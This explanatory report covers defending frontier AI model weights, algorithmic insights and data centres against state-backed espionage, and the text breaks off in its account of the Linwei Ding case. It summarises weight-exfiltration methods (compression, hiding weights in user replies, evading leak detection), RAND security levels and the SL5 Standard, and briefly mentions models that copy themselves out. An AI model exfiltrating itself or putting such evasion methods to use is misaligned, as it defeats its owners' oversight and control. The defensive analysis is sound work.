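# Protecting AI Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure from State-Backed Espionage and Infiltration

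## What is being protected, and from whom

Advanced artificial intelligence has become a target for foreign intelligence services. A frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) takes a lot of money, computing power and expertise to build. A government that lacks one, or wants to hold a rival back, can try to steal a model, copy it, tamper with it, or gain hidden access to the equipment and networks on which it runs. AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators, power utilities and several kinds of government agency are responsible for defending against this, and few of them answer to one another. The field draws on computer security and counterintelligence. Most of the public argument concerns the United States and China.

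A single AI model depends on many companies and facilities. For example, a factory in Taiwan makes its processors, using machines from the Netherlands. Another firm builds the processors into servers and loads the firmware, the low-level software that runs first when a machine starts. The servers go to a data centre, which needs power lines, transformers, cooling plant, network equipment and software to manage the building. Engineers train the model there on data from the web and from contractors, using code that they partly wrote and partly downloaded from public repositories. Customers use the finished model over the internet.

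An outsider could get in at nearly every step of the supply chain. For the data centre alone, WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, covers surveillance malware on servers, cooling systems and building-management software, along with risks from suppliers, vendors' remote connections, foreign investors and the data centre's own customers. Further up the chain, someone could alter firmware or insert malicious code into a public software package. An employee would not need to break in. A customer can put millions of questions to the model and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Data centres can also be attacked physically. WilmerHale notes that in March 2026 drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. WilmerHale sells advice on these risks, so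 its alert is more useful for identifying vulnerabilities than for judging how often they are exploited.

### The assets

A thief would usually want the model weights most. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who argue that the weights combine the results of the computing power, processed data and algorithmic work that went into training. They add that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. They limit the claim to some cases because a thief still needs chips and skilled people to run the model, and the model loses value as newer ones appear.

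Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build or train better models, are harder to guard because they live in people's heads as well as in code and documents, and an engineer can pass one on in conversation. A good insight may improve every model a rival trains afterwards, while a set of stolen weights gives it only one model. Training data also needs protection, and some of it is expensive to collect or clean. So do chips, which are physical goods under export control and limit how much anyone can train. Finally, a company's plans need protection because a rival can prepare for them if it learns how many chips the company has ordered, when it expects to release a model, or which ministry wants to use the model and for what.

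Security specialists assess each of these assets for three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with the owner's permission can read it, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its owner needs it. Copying the weights destroys their confidentiality but leaves them otherwise intact, so a company might not notice. Planting false examples in training data damages integrity. The model still trains and runs, but it may contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes its behaviour when some trigger appears. Cutting the power removes only availability. Protecting one property can weaken another. For example, a spare copy of the weights in a second data centre keeps them available after a fire, but it also adds a place from which they can be stolen.

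Even a single asset therefore needs several kinds of protection. For model weights alone, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists defences against insiders and outsiders, physical security for the data centre, and security for its hardware and software. Theft gets most of the attention, but specialists also worry about sabotage. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, the highest-ranked item for importance was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. Irregular does not sell deterrence, so that ranking seems less open to suspicion than the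 ones about testing and audits.

### One hidden login, several explanations

Espionage is secretly obtaining information that its holder wants to protect. Sabotage is deliberately damaging, disrupting or corrupting a system. Both usually require infiltration, which is gaining hidden access to an organisation or system through people, equipment, software or networks. Pre-positioning is keeping such access in reserve to disrupt the network later.

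Infiltration, espionage and sabotage are easier to distinguish by definition than in an investigation. Suppose a technician at a data centre finds that somebody has been logging in at night to the software that runs the cooling, through an account that belongs to the vendor's maintenance staff. The intruder has changed nothing. This is infiltration, but its purpose is unclear. It might be espionage, since the cooling load reveals when the company is running a big training job, and the building's network may lead to machines that hold more valuable information. It might be the first stage of sabotage. In October 2026, according to WilmerHale, attackers who had got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets raised the temperatures, and the affected stores had to discard stock. Or the intruder may intend to do nothing unless a war starts. American agencies warn that state-sponsored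 hackers already have this kind of access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

Until the intruder acts, the logs can look the same in all of these cases. Investigators have to infer the intruder's purpose from circumstantial evidence, such as whether data left the network, whether the intruder lingered on control systems that hold nothing worth stealing, and what else the same group has done. A group's habits can also mislead. In *AI-enabled Intrusions* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2025), analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describe China's hacking groups as built around keeping access for long periods without detection, which is equally useful for spying and sabotage.

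The difference strongly affects how a government responds. States have spied on one another in peacetime for centuries and mostly tolerated it. Hidden control over a rival's power supply looks more like preparation for war. A defender that can't tell which it has found will be tempted to assume the worse, which can lead to a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

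Specialists would also handle that night-time login differently depending on their field. Cybersecurity specialists ask how someone could get into a system and whether anyone would notice, so they would be inclined to close the vendor's account at once. Counterintelligence officers ask who is behind the intrusion, what they want and whom they have already recruited, and might prefer to leave the account open for a week and watch. Operations security (OPSEC) specialists consider what a rival could work out without breaking in, from small and often unclassified facts. They would want to know why the vendor's website names the data centre as a customer.

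A company can do much of the cybersecurity and OPSEC itself, but counterintelligence depends far more on what governments know. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can address threats from states on its own, and they want governments to share classified intelligence with AI laboratories. This assumes that governments have the intelligence the laboratories need. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*.

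### The states

English-language reporting focuses mainly on China. David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told another House committee in June 2026 that Beijing combines hacking, human sources, academic collaboration and commercial investment to acquire American technology (Mangalorean, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). Academic collaboration and investment are usually legal, so a count of Chinese partnerships or share purchases can't by itself measure espionage. Others at the hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

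Russia is a possible thief of American AI and also appears to use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had broken up a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine that relied on Claude, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026). The concern with Iran is mainly infrastructure. American agencies blamed hackers tied to its Revolutionary Guards for break-ins at US water utilities in 2023. American prosecutors accuse North Korea of placing remote workers in foreign technology firms under false names, largely to earn money. The Gulf states host American companies' data centres and buy advanced chips, and the worry in Washington is more that someone else will gain access to the technology there than that the hosts will steal it.

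China also accuses the United States of spying. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a long intrusion into the centre that keeps China's standard time. In 2014 newspapers published internal NSA documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that described an operation inside the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. These documents are stronger evidence than most public accusations against China rest on. Chinese officials also object to the limits on chips and chip-making machines that Washington coordinates with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, though these are open policy, not spying.

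Any such list partly reflects who publishes. American companies and agencies publish long accounts of attacks on them, but Chinese laboratories seldom do, so the scarcity of reports of theft from them is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

"State-backed" is a loose term that covers three kinds of state involvement. Intelligence or military officers may run an operation themselves. The state may direct other people, by giving a contractor or company a task, or by paying or threatening an individual. Or it may only tolerate what private actors do for their own profit, because it likes the results or sees no reason to intervene. Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category, and evidence of one kind of involvement does not establish another.

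Distillation shows why state direction is hard to establish. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that six AI firms in China had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). These firms have an obvious commercial motive for getting a good model cheaply. Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. They also found that China's release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, is a deliberate strategy "backed by state policy and capital". Both findings could be right even if Beijing never ordered anyone to copy Claude. To show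 state direction, an accuser needs evidence of the instruction, which state funding alone doesn't provide.

### Grades of evidence

Public claims on these matters come with very different amounts of proof behind them. From the strongest to the weakest:

- A court conviction. Prosecutors have proved specific facts against a defendant who could answer back. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage over AI trade secrets. Even here one has to look at what the law required: the American offence turns on the thief intending or knowing that a foreign government would benefit, and prosecutors need not show that any file ever reached it.
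- A criminal charge. Prosecutors have set out a detailed accusation and think they can prove it, but nobody has tested it yet. When the accused are hackers living abroad, a trial may never come.
- An official assessment. An agency or other public body states its conclusion and often keeps back some of the grounds. The three agencies' statement on distillation belongs here, and so does the Chinese ministry's accusation against the NSA. The House committees relied partly on classified briefings, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, so outsiders can check only some of their findings.
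- A press report. Its weight depends on the sources, and on whether a second newsroom can confirm the story.
- An unsupported claim. Someone asserts a thing and shows nothing for it. Official denials often belong here too.

Companies' own findings are hard to grade because different parts of one announcement can deserve different grades. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in only a few cases. Anthropic could see what the group's accounts did on its own systems, so that part is first-hand, though still one company's word. The attribution to China's government is weaker. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it, but Homeland Security News Wire noted that the company did not reveal how it reached that view. Independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution when Fox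 Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. A Chinese embassy spokesman denied the attribution without rebutting it, calling it "unfounded speculation". Anthropic may well be right, but readers outside the company have good reason to believe the campaign happened and much less evidence of who ordered it.

### The public record on stolen weights

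Nobody has publicly proved that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It did note that other kinds of breach have been reported and that security is uneven among developers. Weights have been leaked, as opposed to stolen. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA model, someone posted the files online.

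The finding appears to hold as of early December 2026. The American agencies and the House committees accuse Chinese firms of extracting capabilities through models' outputs, which does not require access to the weights. The closest thing to a new allegation came that month, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale devised by RAND. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Daily Sabah's account of the report, attributes it to two unnamed people and says Reuters could not verify it. The report described how exposed the companies are and did not allege that anyone had taken anything.

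A hobbyist or criminal who stole a frontier model would probably post it or try to sell it, and word would get out, so the lack of public reports is decent evidence that amateurs have not managed it. An intelligence service would keep quiet. The company would still have its own copy and might never learn of the theft, and if it did, it might hesitate to disclose it because of its customers and investors. Governments might know and classify it; the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner attached a classified annex to their findings. The public record therefore can't rule out a few successful thefts by states, but it gives no positive reason to believe they happened. A claim that Beijing or Washington already holds a rival's weights stays in the lowest grade until somebody produces evidence.

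## Theft of model weights and the security levels meant to stop it

Even if no state has stolen a frontier model so far, the difficulty of such a theft matters. A model's weights are a very large file, or a set of files, and a complete copy works as well as the original on any suitable chips. The owner can't switch off a stolen copy, change its behaviour or see what the thief does with it. Most other secrets in the industry are less immediately useful to a thief. For example, a chip design is useless without a factory, and a training method yields nothing without a lot of computing power.

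Training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words) to run a model. Weights are easier to guard than engineers' know-how, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers and, as RAND points out, most uses of a model don't require reading the weights directly.

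Encryption protects model weights while they are stored or being transmitted, but in practice a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Every server that answers customers' questions therefore holds the weights in readable form while running, and a popular service needs many such servers.

### How long a theft would take

Large model weights are harder to steal unnoticed. A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1 terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but a thief who has to stay unnoticed can't use the whole connection. If only 1 gigabyte a day can leave without attracting attention, the copy takes 1,000 days. In that time somebody may well spot the intruder or rebuild the server, and the company will probably have replaced the model.

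A thief may not have to take a model's weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller the file could get. Companies already compress their models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and quickly, whereas a thief can take time to repair a damaged copy. The researchers therefore compressed models much harder than usual, by replacing small groups of weights with references to a short list of typical patterns. They then rebuilt each model and trained it a little further to restore what it had lost.

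Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, the original model scored 56.5%. After compression and repair, it scored 54.9% at 1.15 bits per parameter and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. With AQLM, a leading compression method for ordinary use, the model scored no better than guessing at either size. The repair took about 1 billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01% of the original training. A model with random weights still scored no better than chance after the same training, so the repair was not simply teaching the model the answers.

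Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, counting from weights stored at 16 bits, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to a 14-fold reduction. From an 8-bit file, the reduction is about sevenfold, which shrinks the 1-terabyte model to about 144 gigabytes. Transferring that would take 19 minutes at full speed or 144 days at 1 gigabyte a day.

That is an extrapolation from a very small model, and the next size up did worse. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is unclear whether the larger model compresses badly or just needed more repair. The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger, might be compressed to 0.1 bits. The terabyte would then shrink to 12.5 gigabytes, which could be stolen in under two weeks. But the researchers measured only how far the compressed numbers strayed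 from the originals, and did not fully test whether the model still worked. A defender could reasonably plan around 144 days and treat 12 as a possibility that still needs testing.

The paper also estimates how long such a theft would take and how likely it is to succeed. It assumes that an intruder already controls a server running a model of GPT-4's rumoured size and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. The defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. At the upper end of the paper's assumptions for a text-only service, the theft takes about 6,000 days without compression and almost certainly fails. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188 days and has an 83% chance of success. If each user also receives one image a day, even the uncompressed theft takes only 118 days, because images can hide far more data. Compression therefore matters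 most when the company already keeps its outgoing traffic small.

The 83% figure depends heavily on the chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues describe as highly situational. If the defender has a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of success falls to about 15%. Their model also keeps the chance of detection constant however much data the thief sends, and it leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which the victim might notice.

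They tried three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- They trained a model to be harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%.
- They tested an existing proposal to rearrange the weights at intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker who knows the trick can largely undo it for a single layer, although rebuilding a whole model proved much harder.
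- They hid a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute.

The researchers favour the watermark as cheap and effective. It might help prove a theft, which would be valuable given how little evidence exists at present, but it can't prevent one. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the repair step in the paper's own attack used about 800 times as many, and nobody in the study deliberately tried to remove the watermark. Of the more conventional defences, the paper describes strict upload limits as among the most straightforward and effective.

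### RAND's attackers and levels

Before thieves can send model weights out over the network, they have to gain access to them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 attack vectors, each a way for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Some are mundane, such as cracking passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' products, picking up the signals that equipment gives off or, in the most extreme case, sending soldiers to take over the building. The list also includes distillation. RAND says attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world, although for a few of the most advanced the only evidence is what experts told the researchers.

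A defence against one method of theft does little against the others. A company that patches every server promptly can still lose its weights if someone steals a forgotten second copy. RAND therefore scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, grouped by their resources. It rated eight of the 38 methods infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for capable states. A company that has only defended itself against criminals could easily overlook all eight.

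Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login, access controls, logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
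| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, expert teams hired to break in |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, a security team of about 100 |
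| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special hardware that cannot release the weights, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, because a state may know of several software flaws that the defender does not. RAND warns that these lists are a rough minimum and not a standard to certify against. A company could follow the whole SL3 list and still be breached by a criminal gang through a badly configured server.

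Much of the protection at SL4 and above comes from limiting how much data can leave. Monitoring software can miss a careful thief, but a cable that carries little data slows the theft even if nobody detects it. As an example, RAND suggests that an SL4 system should send out no more than 5% of the weights' size in a year. For the 1-terabyte model, that limit is 50 gigabytes a year, so stealing the whole file would take 20 years and stealing the 144-gigabyte version would take just under three.

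Oddly, the SL5 limit is looser for a model of this size. RAND allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, enough to extract the compressed file in about three months, though several people must review and approve every extraction. Still, the 50-gigabyte limit matches the 5% rule only for a 12-terabyte model. Both limits would need tightening if thieves can compress large models as much as Brown and colleagues compressed a small one. RAND says the SL4 threshold needs more research.

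RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate use. I suspect who is right depends on the service.

When a company uses a model only for its own research, the model's outputs contain much less data than its weights. But if a public chatbot gives 100 million people ten pages of text each per day, as Brown and colleagues assume, it sends out 3 terabytes daily, three times the size of the model's weights. The operator could divide the work among many machines and limit the outgoing data from each, but could not tightly limit the total for the service.

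Confidential computing had much broader support among the experts. It protects the weights while they are in use, when they have to be readable. The chip decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. Before receiving the weights, the chip produces a signed statement of exactly what code it is running, a step called attestation. Irregular explains that this lets the owner confirm that the code won't copy or leak the data. An intruder with full administrator privileges could then switch off the server but not read the model. Irregular and Anthropic have published a joint white paper on building services this way to protect both weights and users' data.

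RAND requires that the protected area run only audited code that outputs nothing but the model's answers, and that it withstand physical attack. In 2024 the versions available for AI chips did not withstand physical attack, and RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND's description of SL5 sets goals but leaves many engineering questions open. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn those goals into a specification. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together about 100 specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre firms. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to arrange, so that by 2028 or 2029 a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft acknowledges contributions from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but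 this does not commit either company to anything.

The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They work for years with up to $1 billion and use access that their government has built up over decades. The main asset to protect is a model that has nearly automated AI research. Because such a model may earn its owner more by doing research internally than by serving customers, the design can operate without an internet connection.

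The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Training, fine-tuning and running a model all happen there, as does research into its inner workings. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, so researchers can't run commands on the weights interactively. Experiments that the AI designs run elsewhere in the SL5 network, on confined machines with few privileges.

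Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft leaves companies to set the limit according to the size of the model and the attacker they expect. To stay within it, a company might delete a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its final answer. Data too large to send within the limit has to travel on encrypted disks or similar media.

The wider SL5 network can span several sites. Data sent between them passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The draft takes this from the NSA's "Rule of Two".

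The buildings follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Computers leak faint radio signals and disturb the power supply in ways that reveal what they are doing, so the rooms need shielding and separate power conditioning. Windows, phones and wireless devices are banned, with a narrow exception for windows that safety codes require. Racks in the enclaves sit in their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Nobody may be in the room alone, and staff vetting tiers determine who may enter without an escort.

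Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to stay secure even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Each chip should control who can read its memory, encrypt what it sends to neighbouring chips, reject unsigned code and resist tampering. Existing products don't meet this standard. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker might leak data by running several approved operations in an unusual order. Current chips cannot prevent this. One proposed remedy is for the chip's firmware to accept only approved sequences.

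Supplier controls cover everything a company brings in from outside. The company would keep a ranked inventory of its suppliers, impose the same security terms on their subcontractors, inspect critical parts for tampering and counterfeits, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. It would also screen incoming data for hidden instructions and poisoned examples. The draft recommends several suppliers for each critical component but says the market may not offer them.

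The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data from a skilled attacker. It also expresses doubt that long-distance links can be secured against states, even with two encryptors. If they can't, training one model across several sites might become impractical, because the necessary data would have to travel on physical media. An appendix adds more basic uncertainties, including whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and how far a facility's security can be trusted when its own company certifies it. The draft also counts AI models that try to copy themselves out as a threat, but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

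### Where the developers stand

AI companies have publicly promised much less than SL5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It also said it was limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that held its weights. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale and recommended levels up to SL4, which they reserved for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security once a model reached a "High" level of capability. These policies are voluntary and the companies can rewrite them, so a commitment made one year is poor evidence of the security in place the next.

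Outside estimates are mostly pessimistic. Two unnamed sources in the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If they are right, the companies might keep out criminals but should not expect to stop even the routine operations of a leading intelligence service. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, says that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. In the talk *Security*, a lead author of the SL5 Standard said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. That practice would fail RAND's requirements for SL2.

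None of these people has published an audit, and several of them work on persuading companies to improve their security. Their estimates may be right, but they are informed opinion. More reassuringly, many of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought companies had already adopted many of the lower-level measures.

Public standards are also still in development. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of gaps in existing rules, argues that the data centres used to train frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the American government's standards agency, is an initial draft with basic recommendations. Customers and regulators who want to know how secure a laboratory is must rely mostly on the laboratory's own account.

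### Whether SL5 is worth building

The case for SL5 assumes that a state would put its best people and a great deal of money into stealing weights. States have worked hard to steal other technology. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion, and says China stole many of its plans. Court records give some support to claims of this kind. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to hack defence contractors and send military data to China.

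A frontier model may be out of date within a year, while a fighter jet's plans stay useful for decades. A state that just wants a good model can download an open-weight one, distil a better one or hire away engineers. Saving the cost of training would not justify a $1 billion operation to steal the models whose training costs RAND estimated in 2024, though training has become more expensive since. Securing the weights also doesn't protect algorithmic insights, for which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate set of five security levels.

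These objections seem strong for most models now on sale, but they are much weaker for a model that can do AI research by itself, especially if the thief can't buy enough chips to train a rival. Having such a model even a few months earlier could be worth far more than $1 billion. SL5 therefore looks justified for a small number of future models, if they arrive. The standard gives a lot of discretion to the company that would bear the cost, because it lets each company decide which of its own models qualify.

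The case for starting now is stronger for some measures than for others. Chip makers fix a chip's security features before manufacturing begins, shielding a building is expensive once the machines are in, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the hardest measures might take five years. But a company that builds today has to guess at some requirements, because the SL5 draft has not settled how much shielding the racks need, how much data may leave an enclave, or whether one model can train across several sites. A wrong guess could produce a very expensive building that neither stops attackers nor suits the research. It is probably sensible to begin with measures that almost any version of the standard will require, such as better accelerators, and to leave the disputed details until someone has tested them.

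The effect on research is the least certain part. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by keeping only the most sensitive work inside the enclaves, but they don't estimate how much would remain, and it could be large. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need to examine its weights interactively, which isn't allowed inside the enclaves. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impossible. A company that accepts the restrictions alone also risks falling behind its competitors. Until a laboratory runs a real project under these rules and reports how much longer it took, there will be little evidence that the slowdown is bearable.

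Experts disagree about whether any usable system can resist an operation by a top state. In RAND's study, their views ranged from thinking that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to thinking that SL3 was already enough to stop everyone. RAND's examples of serious breaches support the more pessimistic view, since they include American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had strong reasons to protect themselves. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

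Two years later, RAND was more hopeful about a narrower problem. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, and says companies could build it now with proven technology. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses devices that let data pass in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The earlier report was pessimistic mainly about systems connected to the internet, so the two reports are consistent. But RAND is still asking others to start detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on an architecture that has not yet been tested by an attack on a real facility.

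Even a finished SL5 facility would be hard to test. A company can hire excellent people to break in, but it can't hire 1,000 of them for several years and give them an intelligence service's existing access. A long period without a detected breach would also be weak evidence of security, because these attackers are good at leaving no trace. This is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to have achieved SL5, but a weaker reason to reject the measures, since isolated machines, narrow connections and better chips would also obstruct the far more numerous attacks that fall short of a state's best effort.

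## Employees as a route into AI companies

Isolated networks and upload limits work best against outsiders. An insider already has legitimate access to a company's systems, buildings or secrets. Contractors, interns and cleaners are insiders as much as researchers are, and most never do any harm. Those who do fall into roughly four types:

- A volunteer takes secrets on their own initiative, perhaps for money, out of resentment or to start a business. A foreign government may learn of the theft only afterwards, or never.
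- A recruited or coerced employee acts for an outsider who has paid, persuaded or threatened them. In 2022 an American jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private data about users linked to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished.
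- An applicant under a false identity deceives the company from the start. The login is genuine, but the person using it is not who the company thinks it hired.
- A careless employee means no harm but says too much at a conference, or does a colleague a favour without asking why.

Different types of insider call for different defences. Identity checks can expose an applicant using a false identity but can't predict whether an honest engineer will turn against the company three years after joining. One type can also become another, for example when a foreign intelligence service notices a volunteer and starts paying them.

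### Why know-how leaks more easily than weights

Model weights are stored in a few known places, so a company can concentrate its defences there, but algorithmic insights are scattered across files, chat threads and people's memories. RAND's later report lists 44 ways to obtain these insights and warns that they can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

An upload limit would greatly slow the theft of model weights but do little to stop an employee from leaking what colleagues say. RAND suggested a limit of 50 gigabytes a year for a 1-terabyte model at SL4. An hour of speech comes to about 9,000 words, or 55 kilobytes of text, so that limit would still allow about 900,000 hour-long transcripts a year. An employee can also remember the one important sentence without uploading anything.

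The insights can be very valuable. According to RAND, better algorithms from 2012 to 2023 halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of algorithmic progress is worth nearly as much as tripling one's supply of chips, which matters a lot to a country that can't freely buy them. A thief would gain less, because researchers published much of that progress and a competent rival would soon have rediscovered some of the rest.

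Experts consulted by RAND rated human spying, and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, by contrast, several methods are feasible only for states. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the work so that few people know all of it. The milder versions resemble ordinary good practice, but at the two highest levels RAND expects limits on researchers' travel and communications, and thinks a company might need government help.

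A company still has to protect its weights, because someone who holds them can work out some of the methods used to make them. It can reasonably set the security levels for weights and insights separately. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for weights and only the second for insights, because the company thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

Some insights are also easier to transfer than others. An improvement to a training method may take only a sentence to describe, while an explanation of how to make ten thousand chips work together may fill thousands of pages. Linwei Ding took documents of the latter kind, which may be of limited use without the engineers who wrote them.

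### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains and runs large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of what he did, but it consists of accusations, and the later guilty verdict did not confirm every detail.

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems for running other firms' chips, its custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

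Google logged file transfers and had a system to detect data leaving its network. Ding allegedly got around that system by copying text from the original files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. He did not need to hack anything because his job gave him access to the material.

The figures for how much the former Google engineer took differ because they count different things. Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* puts the total at roughly 14,000 pages, with 105 documents at the core of the case.

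Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. According to one Zhisuan document, the team had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

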